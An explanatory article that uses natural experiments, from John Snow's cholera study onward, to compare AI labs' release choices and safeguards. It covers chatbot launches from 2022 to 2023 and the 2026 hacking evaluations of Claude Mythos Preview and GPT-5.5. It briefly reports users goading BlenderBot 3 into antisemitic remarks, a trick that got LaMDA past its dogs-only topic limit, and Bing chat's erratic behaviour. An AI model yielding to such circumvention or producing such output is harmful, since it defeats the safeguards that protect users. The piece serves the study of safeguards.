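# Rival AI labs' release choices as natural experiments on safeguards

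## Release methods and natural experiments

After training an AI model, a lab must decide who may use it, through what interface and with which safeguards. Together, these choices are the lab's *release posture*. Some companies have shown a new model only in a small demonstration. Others have opened it to the public as a chatbot, sold access to software makers, admitted a short list of approved organisations, or published the model for anyone to download. A *safeguard* is a specific measure for preventing, limiting or detecting harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or checking a customer's identity before opening an account.

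Rival labs have often released systems of similar ability in quite different ways. Suppose one company's image generator blocks pictures of real people, a competitor's doesn't, and the competitor's is involved in far more *incidents*, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The block may well explain the difference, but the two companies probably also differ in their customers, their prices and how closely journalists watch them. Epidemiologists have faced this sort of problem since the nineteenth century. One of their solutions is to look for a *natural experiment*, a comparison in which circumstances, rather than a researcher, gave similar groups different treatment.

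### Models, weights and the systems around them

An AI model consists of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Everyone else has to send requests to a machine that holds a copy. A *hosted system* is a model that runs on the servers of its developer or a partner. People use it through a chat page or app, or through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets other software send the requests. A firm that builds a model into its own product usually uses an API.

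*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the model from the system around it, which can include an interface, a content filter and usage logs. It argues that safety measures are better seen as an attribute of the system than as a feature of the model. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, however. Refusal training changes the weights, so any copy of them includes its effects. A filter that screens each request is separate software, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

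### Six levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual classification of release options. It places systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 at six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen outputs | DeepMind's Gopher | All use |
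| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 | The next stage, but no weights already published |
| Hosted | A chat page or similar interface | ChatGPT, Midjourney | Filters, monitoring, accounts, corrections, withdrawal |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, with a narrower view of the final use |
| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Training before release and licence terms |
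| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | Training before release and licence terms |

Staged release is a timetable that a lab can combine with any of the other methods. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between the stages. A lab can also lose control of the timetable. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

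A limited demo is a narrow kind of hosted access that a lab can easily end. Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demo and took the demo down within three days, after critics pointed to risks such as disinformation.

Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the technical level. *Vetted access*, meaning release only to users or organisations the lab has approved, can apply to a chat page, an API or a download. The lab can later revoke approval on a hosted system. But an approved user can pass a downloaded file to someone else, so vetting slows the spread of the weights without guaranteeing that they stay with approved users.

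Most of the familiar safeguards depend on hosting. A host can run every request through a filter and choose what the filter blocks. Stable Diffusion's filter mainly stopped sexually explicit images and let violence and gore through. A host can also keep logs, cap outputs per user and close the accounts of people who break the rules. If a flaw is discovered, the host can change the system for everyone at once or switch it off. When the model runs on a user's own machine, the user can delete the filter, and the developer can't see requests or close the user's account.

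Open and closed releases differ most in how well a lab can correct or recall a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a repaired version of an open-weight model helps only if the people running the old version choose to adopt it. They also describe open release as one-directional, since a lab can open a closed model at any time but cannot close one whose weights are already in circulation.

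Some protection survives publication. Refusal training stays in the weights until someone removes it by *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on new examples. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training is more durable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A licence can forbid harmful uses, as those of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion do, but a developer who cannot see how the model is used will struggle to enforce it.

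The six levels don't measure how many people use a model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which covers the money, equipment and skill a person needs to use it. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end processors, at a cost of $200,000 or more before servers. Renting machines is often easier, and smaller models run on a personal computer. But a closed model with a free chat page takes no payment, special equipment or technical skill to use. An open-weight model may therefore have fewer users than a closed one, and its developer will know less about who they are.

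### Why a randomised trial shows cause

The most reliable way to learn whether a safeguard works would be to assign it at random. A researcher would give a random half of a large group of users a system with a filter, give the other half the same system without it, and count the harm in each group. Both halves would have roughly equal shares of malicious users, careless users and experts, because assignment wouldn't depend on who they are. Any difference in harm too large to be due to chance would then come from the filter.

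Random assignment is so useful because nobody has to know in advance which other factors matter. A *confounder* is a factor that affects both the treatment (here, the release posture) and the outcome (the number of incidents), and so can make one look like the cause of the other. Researchers can adjust for measured confounders, but random assignment balances, on average, even the unmeasured ones, as de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*.

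Labs do not decide at random whether to publish their weights. Governments rarely assign policies at random either, so public health researchers have learned to study the effects of policies without randomization. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment broadly, as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to something. In 2018, for instance, Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol and England did not, so researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries.

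Such a comparison can substitute for a trial if the groups are otherwise similar. Some authors reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which the assignment was as good as random. Craig and colleagues put those cases at one end of a spectrum, and de Vocht and colleagues also describe a continuum of plausibility. Judging where a study falls on it depends mostly on knowing in detail how each group came to receive its treatment, and statistical technique cannot replace that knowledge. De Vocht and colleagues warn that the label can make an ordinary observational study seem more authoritative than it is.

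### Two water companies in London

In the classic natural experiment, assignment was close to random. In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors disagreed about how cholera spread. The London physician John Snow believed that people caught the disease by swallowing something that came from earlier patients, often in drinking water contaminated with sewage. Snow's *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) tests this idea using two rival companies that piped Thames water to south London.

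During the epidemic of 1849, the Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company both drew their water from stretches of the river full of London's sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its works upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company stayed at Battersea. The two had once competed street by street, so in many districts their pipes ran down the same road and neighbours got their water from different companies. Owners or occupiers had picked the supplier years earlier, and the tenants often didn't know which one they had. Snow wrote that some 300,000 people had been divided into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

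When cholera returned in 1854, Snow obtained the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and tried to find out which company supplied water to each house. Residents often couldn't tell him, so he looked for receipts. Where there were none, he tested the water with silver nitrate, which reveals salt. Water from the Southwark and Vauxhall company contained about 38 grains of salt per gallon, and water from the Lambeth company contained less than one. A colleague, John Joseph Whiting, made inquiries in the districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served. Snow then divided the deaths among each company's customers by the number of houses it supplied.

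| Part of the 1854 epidemic | Southwark and Vauxhall (40,046 houses) | Lambeth (26,107 houses) |
|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 286 deaths, or 71 per 10,000 houses | 14 deaths, or 5 per 10,000 houses |
| First seven weeks | 1,263 deaths, or 315 per 10,000 houses | 98 deaths, or 37 per 10,000 houses |

These famous rates cover each company's entire territory, including districts where it had no competitor, so they partly compare neighbourhoods that were not alike. *Historiographical Unpacking*, a historian's reconstruction of the inquiry, explains that Snow knew how many houses each company served in total but not how many it served in each sub-district. He later got usable figures, and his 1856 follow-up article, *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, covers 21 sub-districts that he had investigated in person, most of them with both suppliers. It gives 47.2 deaths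 per 10,000 people on Southwark and Vauxhall water against 6.8 on Lambeth water, a ratio of about seven to one rather than fourteen to one. A re-analysis by Coleman (2020), *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'*, also supports Snow's conclusion that water was the main cause.

### What a comparison of labs would need

Snow could identify the source of water as the one difference between the two groups. Two AI releases may differ in their filters, price, minimum age and availability of weights at once. If they do, a difference in incidents may be evidence about each release as a whole, but researchers cannot attribute it to any single safeguard without further evidence.

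The groups also have to be alike in other respects. Each company served rich and poor people in large and small houses, and districts with Lambeth water had suffered at least as badly as the others in 1849, before the company moved. For AI, the systems need similar abilities and similar users. Comparing a weak model that has strict filters with a powerful model that has none would not isolate the effect of the filters.

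Snow could compare death rates because registrars recorded cholera deaths by the same procedure whichever company supplied the house, and he knew how many houses each company supplied. For AI, the equivalent of the number of houses is *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Researchers also have to search for harm equally thoroughly in both systems. Otherwise the result suffers from *detection bias*, the error that arises when people are more likely to notice and report harm from one system than from another.

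Matching each case to the right source matters just as much. An official inquiry after the epidemic matched lists of deaths to the companies' lists of houses on paper, and found a gap of only three and a half to one where Snow had found six to one. Snow blamed the irregular house numbers. Most of the deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, so most of the mistakes moved a death from that company to Lambeth and made the two look more alike than they were. An investigator who guesses which model produced a fake image risks understating the difference between models in the same way.

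The reason for the difference needs checking too. The Lambeth Company chose to move its water intake, and an Act of 1852 required the other London companies to stop using the tidal Thames by August 1855. But households already had their suppliers from a time when both companies' water was about equally foul, so they had not sorted themselves by their risk of cholera. De Vocht and colleagues give the contrasting example of a fast-food chain that chose to print calorie counts on its menus. People who eat there may differ from people who eat elsewhere, so comparing their orders could mislead. With AI, the choices of both labs and users need examining. A lab may restrict a model because it expects trouble, and a user with bad intentions may pick whichever system is least restricted.

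One group's treatment also must not affect the other group's outcome. Even in London this held only in part. The ratio between the companies fell from fourteen to one after four weeks to between eight and nine to one after seven, and Snow thought that cholera was by then also reaching Lambeth customers in other ways, such as from person to person. In AI the main worry is *displacement*, in which users blocked on one system move to another that lets them do the same thing. Suppose two services would each see 100 harmful uses a month. One adds a filter that stops 80, and 60 of those uses move to the other service. The filtered service now has 20 harmful uses and its rival has 160, so the filter seems to prevent seven-eighths of the harm, although the total has fallen by only a tenth, from 200 to 180.

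AI labs released comparable systems in different ways from 2019 to 2026, and the incidents that followed may show which safeguards matter. Testing this means first stating exactly what differs between two releases and checking that the systems are comparable, then counting the incidents, dividing the counts by usage, and looking for confounders. Image generators and language models are the main cases because labs have released both kinds as hosted systems and as downloadable weights. The last step is to look for stronger designs, which include sending identical requests to several systems, following one system before and after a change, and finding changes that someone outside the lab imposed.

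## Saying exactly what differs between two releases

In August 2022, Meta and Google each invited the public to try an experimental chatbot. Meta's BlenderBot 3 would talk about almost anything with any adult in the United States. Google opened a waitlist for AI Test Kitchen, an app that offered its language model LaMDA only in three narrow demos. ZDNET's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* noted that Google's approach was more constrained. Within days BlenderBot 3 was in the news for repeating antisemitic stereotypes, but no comparable scandal followed Google's demos.

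Topic limits were only one of many differences between the two releases, so we can't conclude from them that narrow demos prevent incidents. The four systems that the same two companies and other teams released over the next seven months differed in still more ways.

### Following a request through the system

A researcher can list the safeguards behind a label such as "limited demo" or "open chat" by following one request from the user to the reply and noting every point where the lab could have blocked or changed something.

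Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) describes the route a user's message took. The user first had to come off a waitlist and sign in with a Microsoft account, which helped the company act against people who broke the rules. Bing then passed the message to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with the recent conversation, the top search results and a *metaprompt*, a set of standing instructions about how to behave. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, checked users' messages and Bing's replies for harmful content. If they flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary web search. Microsoft later also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation.

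BlenderBot 3 had some of the same parts, arranged differently. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate safety classifier and a keyword list that checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for self-harm and some medical topics, including covid. The previous version, BlenderBot 2, had learned in training to avoid unsafe replies. For BlenderBot 3, the team relied on the separate classifier instead because their tests suggested it was safer and kept the conversation engaging.

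*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a Google model that wrote several candidate replies, scored them for safety and discarded those that scored badly. For the public demos, Google added filters for words and phrases that broke its policies, plus a technique for keeping conversations on topic. One demo let people imagine a place, another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and the third was limited to conversations about dogs.

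OpenAI relied more on training. Human raters ranked alternative replies, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT to give replies that this model predicted would rank highly. OpenAI (2022) credited this method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, with large reductions in harmful and untruthful output. OpenAI also used a separate filter to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content.

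The table applies the same exercise to all six systems. The entries describe each system at launch unless they give a date, and "unclear" means that the company's launch material doesn't settle the point. Galactica was a Meta model for scientific writing. Bard was Google's answer to ChatGPT.

| System | Access limits | Topic limits | Refusal training | Output filter | Length limit | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
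| BlenderBot 3 (5 August 2022) | US adults, no waitlist | None, apart from a few prepared answers | No | Yes | None | Two smaller versions public, largest on application |
| LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen (August 2022) | Waitlist, small groups | Three set tasks | Safety fine-tuning | Yes | Unclear | Withheld |
| Galactica (15 November 2022) | Open demo | Meant for science | None reported | Unclear | Not a chat system | Available to researchers |
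| ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | Free, no waitlist | None | Yes | Yes | None announced | Withheld |
| Bing chat (7 February 2023) | Waitlist and account | None; barred from discussing itself from 17 February | Unclear | Yes | None; five turns from 17 February | Withheld |
| Bard (21 March 2023) | Waitlist, US and UK | None | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Withheld |

Even this table simplifies the releases. LaMDA's safety fine-tuning mainly taught the model to recognise unsafe replies, which is similar to refusal training but not quite the same. Two people filling in the table could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as refusal training.

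A plain "yes" in the table also doesn't show how well a safeguard works. Meta's researchers later retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on real conversations from the demo, and both versions would get a "yes". *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the retrained version scored 98 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages from those conversations, while the original scored 51. The test put the original at a disadvantage, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed.

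A comparison needs a date for each system as well as a name, because a system can change after release. Microsoft wrote that it was changing Bing daily during the preview, so Bing chat in its first week and Bing chat a month later were, strictly speaking, different treatments.

### What followed each release

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on Friday, 5 August 2022. By Monday, Fortune (2022) had reported that users had got it to display antisemitic stereotypes and repeat election-denial claims. Meta kept the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the responses painful to see but defended public demos as important for building robust systems, according to a second Fortune (2022) report.

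Meta also published how often users flagged the bot's messages, which is unusually helpful for later comparisons. Users could give any message a thumbs down and pick a reason. In an update to its launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI reported feedback on 260,000 bot messages. Users had flagged 0.11% of them (just under 300) as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. In an earlier sample of 9,197 messages, the rate for rude or inappropriate replies was 0.16%.

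These figures are less reassuring than they sound because they depend on users choosing to flag bad messages. Xu and colleagues analysed about 2.8 million bot messages from the launch to 17 November 2022 and found that users had flagged 0.10% as inappropriate. Paid raters then judged a sample of messages, with three people rating each one, and considered 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, eleven times the share that users had flagged. If the sample was typical, that would be roughly 30,000 messages. The flags were also unreliable, since users had flagged some replies as inappropriate that the raters considered good, and these made up 46% of such flags.

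The rate also depended heavily on the conversation. Xu and colleagues separated out the conversations in which the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages, about a quarter of the total. In many of them, users were goading the bot or being abusive. The raters found 2.4% of BlenderBot's replies inappropriate in this group and 0.59% in the rest. So the same system with the same safeguards could have a rate about four times higher depending on who was talking to it.

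LaMDA's best-known controversy came before the public demos opened, when only Google's own staff could use the model. Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022) recalled, when sign-ups began, that a Google engineer had become convinced LaMDA was sentient. The recorded trouble after the demos opened was minor. In September, Willison (2022) noted that users could easily get around the dogs-only rule by asking to talk about something else and suggesting that a mention of a dog at the end would make it count. LaMDA would go along with this.

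Meta opened its Galactica demo on 15 November 2022 and closed it on 17 November, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Meta had advertised a model that could summarise academic literature and write scientific code, but its output was often plausible and false. VentureBeat (2023) describes an outcry among people appalled by the unscientific output. Unlike BlenderBot's critics, they were mainly worried about errors. Galactica had avoided the descent into bigotry seen in many earlier chatbots, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

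In its announcement, the team thanked the community for its feedback and said the models were still available to researchers, but gave no reason for the pause. The Conversation reported that anyone could still use the model's code, so Meta had closed only the easiest way to use Galactica.

ChatGPT followed less than two weeks later. OpenAI's list of known limitations began with plausible but wrong answers, the problem that had brought down Galactica. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. ChatGPT stayed online, and an account quoted by Willison cites OpenAI's president as saying that it had a million users within five days.

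Withdrawal is therefore a poor measure of harm. Galactica and ChatGPT both presented falsehoods as fact, but only Galactica was withdrawn. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had produced antisemitic remarks in its first weekend, yet it was still collecting conversations the day Meta took Galactica down. The decision to withdraw a model depends on what the company had promised, who complained and how much embarrassment the company was willing to tolerate.

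Microsoft announced the new Bing as a preview on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Testers soon found that it got the current year wrong, made mistakes in financial calculations and described future events in the past tense, according to Fortune (2023). Its manner drew more attention than these errors. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, described a conversation with it so unsettling that he had trouble sleeping afterward.

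By then, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* had reported that trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. The post also reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive, but that figure measures satisfaction, so it can't be compared with Meta's share of inappropriate messages.

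On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five turns each and 50 turns a day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. The conversations that made Bing notorious seem to have come from a small, unusual share of its use. The average BlenderBot conversation was about 23 messages long, more than twice the ten messages Bing's new limit allowed.

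Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and later to ten (Windows Central, *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*).

Bard had its first incident before the public could use it. In February 2023, a promotional clip showed the chatbot making a factual error, and Google's market value fell by $100 billion overnight, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. No waitlist or limit on users could have prevented that. Google staff were also warning against a launch. One internal message, which almost 7,000 people reportedly saw, called Bard "worse than useless". Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, adds that Bard had given potentially deadly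 advice on scuba diving and landing a plane.

Google opened sign-ups for Bard in the US and UK on 21 March. Small (2023), in *'Things Will Go Wrong.' Google Releases Its Chatbot Bard With Caution*, put the first group at 10,000 "trusted" users. Hsiao and Collins (2023) announced the release in *Try Bard and share your feedback* and left in one of Bard's mistakes as a warning. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant.

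### Did the narrow demos prevent incidents?

The comparison between LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 looks much weaker once the details are filled in. The topic limits might have kept LaMDA out of trouble. But Google was admitting people in small groups, and with so few users a scandal was unlikely whether or not the limits had any effect. Before the demos opened, Google had also brought in product experts to attack the system and look for harmful output, and it had its own filters and safety fine-tuning. Any of these could explain why there was no scandal.

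People could get around the limits, as the trick with the dogs shows. The limits may still have helped, because most people probably didn't try, and a person who has to invent a trick knows that they are misusing the demo. But the absence of a scandal doesn't show how much misuse the limits prevented.

The engineer's claim about LaMDA complicates this further, because the model caused its biggest controversy when access was narrowest, before anyone outside Google could use it. Staff could talk to it more freely than visitors to the Test Kitchen could, so one could argue that the episode supports topic limits. It certainly doesn't support the idea that withholding a system from the public is enough to keep it out of the news.

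Open-ended chat with the general public doesn't seem to be enough to cause a scandal like BlenderBot's. If it were, ChatGPT should have had a larger one, since it had no waitlist and no topic limits. OpenAI acknowledged harmful and biased replies, but these didn't define ChatGPT's launch as such replies had defined BlenderBot's. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had trained the model to turn down inappropriate requests, while Meta had left that job to a separate classifier.

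Bing had a waitlist, yet it was in serious trouble within ten days. Microsoft may have had early notice. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, the company had publicly tested a version of the chatbot in India, and complaints similar to the later ones were online by November 2022. Companies often justify limited releases as a way to find problems before they spread, but that works only if someone acts on what the early users report.

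A better test of topic limits would compare the same model with and without them. Bard comes closest, since Google built it on a smaller version of LaMDA and let it discuss almost anything. However, Google had also trained Bard on human feedback, admitted users in only two countries and limited the length of conversations, perhaps because of what happened to Bing. If Bard had caused more or less trouble than the Test Kitchen demos, the topic limits would be only one of several possible reasons.

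### Thirty-two combinations and six chatbots

This keeps happening because there are more possible combinations of safeguards than chatbots. Apart from the weights, the table has five columns. If each is treated as a yes-or-no safeguard, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Six chatbots can fill at most six of them, so at least 26 have no example. Adding the choice of whether to publish the weights doubles the total to 64.

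Statistical adjustment can't get around the shortage. Even if each safeguard changed the incident rate by a fixed amount, whatever else was in place, an analyst would have six unknowns: the rate with no safeguards and the effect of each of the five safeguards. Six chatbots supply six equations, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns if the safeguards vary in the right way. No data would be left to check the answer, and a single unlucky news story about one chatbot could change every estimate.

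The safeguards don't vary in a way that isolates the effect of each one. Four of the six systems had an output filter, and the launch material for the other two doesn't make clear whether they did. If all six had one, nobody could separate the filter's effect from the rate that chatbots would have had without it. The effects of different safeguards also may not simply add up. Refusal training and an output filter will often catch the same requests, so whichever is added second may appear to do very little.

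An alternative is to look for two systems that match in every column but one. BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT are the best candidates. Neither had a waitlist, topic limits or a limit on length, and both had an output filter, but only ChatGPT had refusal training. This is some evidence that refusal training reduces offensive replies, but not strong evidence, because the table leaves out so much. The two systems ran on different underlying models, BlenderBot could search the web and remember earlier conversations, and the filters may have differed in quality. OpenAI's launch post also gives no rate to compare with Meta's.

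The product stayed the same when Microsoft limited Bing to five turns, but Popular Science reported that two other restrictions arrived on the same Friday, the daily maximum and a ban on discussing Bing itself. Fast Company Middle East reported that the chatbot also began to decline questions it would have answered a week earlier, especially about how it worked. If complaints about emotional outbursts fell afterward, the ban may have contributed as much as the five-turn limit.

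Anyone can check how the limit would work. Microsoft had traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, and the limit ended sessions after five. If Microsoft's diagnosis was right, the limit must have removed that cause. This reasoning doesn't show how much trouble remained in short conversations.

Researchers with access to a model can avoid this difficulty by changing one thing at a time. Xu and colleagues did this with a small version of BlenderBot 3. They measured how often its replies were safe in the most hostile conversations from the demo, and used an automatic rater to estimate what share of its replies were good.

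| Version of the small BlenderBot 3 | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Replies rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on feedback from the demo | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, plus one fixed reply for unsafe situations | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same, plus varied replies, and training not to use them in safe situations | 99.6% | 90.4% |

The first addition made the model very safe but nearly useless. The researchers suspected that a single stock phrase was too easy to overuse, so the model produced it even when nothing was wrong. Varying the phrase and penalising it in harmless conversations kept almost all the safety and restored the quality. Because the versions started from the same model and took the same test, the differences can be attributed to the added training. But these are laboratory scores for a small model, and no one knows how they would translate into incidents among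 the public.

### What the six releases can rule out

A single counterexample is still enough to refute a sweeping claim. Bing shows that a waitlist doesn't guarantee a quiet launch. BlenderBot 3 had a classifier and a keyword list and still produced antisemitic remarks, so an output filter isn't sufficient to prevent them. ChatGPT and Bard were both trained with human feedback, and both confidently stated falsehoods. OpenAI said this was hard to fix because that training had no source of truth to check answers against, and because making the model more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

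None of these examples shows that the safeguard is useless. A filter that stops nine offensive replies in ten still lets one through, and with enough conversations a journalist will see one. We can learn from the six releases that a safeguard failed at least once, but rarely how often it worked.

They also cover a narrow range of harm. Most of what observers recorded was offensive or false text, and much of the damage was to the companies' reputations or, in Google's case, its share price. The deadly diving advice could have done more serious harm if anyone had followed it. Sign-in requirements and account bans mainly target people who deliberately misuse a system, for fraud or harassment for instance, so the incidents that made these launches famous barely test those safeguards. They also barely test the effects of publishing model weights. Meta released smaller versions of BlenderBot 3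 for download, but the remarks that caused the scandal came from the chat page on its own website, where the company's filters were running.

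## Checking that two systems are comparable

BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT shared most of their release conditions but ran on different models. A weaker model may cause less harm because it can do less, so a fair comparison of release choices needs two systems that could do about the same damage if nothing restrained them. In April 2026, two labs came close to providing such a pair with models that were unusually good at breaking into computers.

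Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to some 40 to 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers, with safeguards meant to stop attackers from using it. On 7 May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. By then, the press was describing the two labs' models as nearly equal at hacking. If they were, the main difference between the releases was who could use the models and under what restrictions.

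### Ability, price, speed, tools and date

Researchers should match the systems on ability measured with the safeguards switched off. A strong model whose filter makes it fail half of a set of hacking tests would score the same as a weak, unfiltered model that fails the same half. Matching the two on those scores would hide the filter's effect, which the comparison is supposed to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could avoid this problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave it both the launch version and a version with reduced refusals, according to the model's *system card*, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release.

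The other features affect how much a user can do with that ability. The table uses the launch terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 7 April 2026 | 23 April 2026, API a day later |
| Users | Some 40 to 50 organisations | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers |
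| Price per million tokens | $25 in, $125 out | $5 in, $30 out |
| Speed | No figure on the launch page | Same time per token as GPT-5.4 |
| Typical tools | Partners' own code-scanning systems | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Main barrier to attackers | Vetting of organisations | Refusals, monitoring, account bans |

Mythos cost five times as much as GPT-5.5 for input and about four times as much for output. This price gap matters because these models do better when they can work for longer. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens in its longest tests and found that performance was still improving at that limit. At the input price alone, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 on Mythos and $500 on GPT-5.5, so one attempt with Mythos would cost as much as five with GPT-5.5. But list prices can be misleading, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in credits for its partners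 and other participants, and because a model that needs fewer tokens can be cheaper per finished job.

Tools are harder to match. AISI tests with its own standard software, but Anthropic's partners used more elaborate systems that map a codebase, divide the search among many copies of the model and sort the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*) pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help of this kind. If that result holds generally, researchers need to match the model and its tools together.

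The dates are sixteen days apart, which is close enough for a comparison. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the length grows by about 8% in sixteen days. Over a gap of seven months it would nearly triple, and no adjustment for price or tools could make up for that.

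### What ten runs can show

One of the two ways AISI tested both models was with *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4, the previous OpenAI model, succeeded 52.4% of the time.

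The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos, the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10.

The difference on the expert tasks is tiny. AISI averages five runs of each task, and the published percentages are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks, which would mean 75 successes against 72 out of 105 runs. GPT-5.5's expert score in AISI's pre-release test had a margin of error of ±15.9 percentage points, more than five times the gap between the two models.

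Ten runs leave even more room for chance. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For GPT-5.5, with p = 0.2 and n = 10, this gives (0.392 ± 0.314) ÷ 1.384, or about 6% to 51%. For Mythos, with p = 0.3, it gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. A similar calculation gives a range for the difference, from GPT-5.5 being 26 points better to Mythos being 44 points better.

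Two identical models would usually get different scores on a test this small. If both had a true success rate of 25%, their totals after ten runs each would differ about four times in five. AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 20% and 30%.

"Comparable" here means only that AISI found no difference between the models, using a test that could detect only a very large one. To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how big a gap would matter, then do enough runs to rule out anything bigger.

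Even so, the ten runs are useful for comparing safeguards, because they show that both models can sometimes do something that no earlier model could. An attacker who can keep trying may not care much about the exact success rate. At 20%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%, and at 30% it is 97%. But real attackers may not get ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

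Counting completed steps would give more information per run than counting complete attacks. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model at the time, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

### Which version of Mythos?

The scores also changed from one report to the next.

| Report | Expert tasks: Mythos | Expert tasks: GPT-5.5 | Full attacks: Mythos | Full attacks: GPT-5.5 |
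|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first Mythos report, April | 73% | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 system card, April | – | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 |
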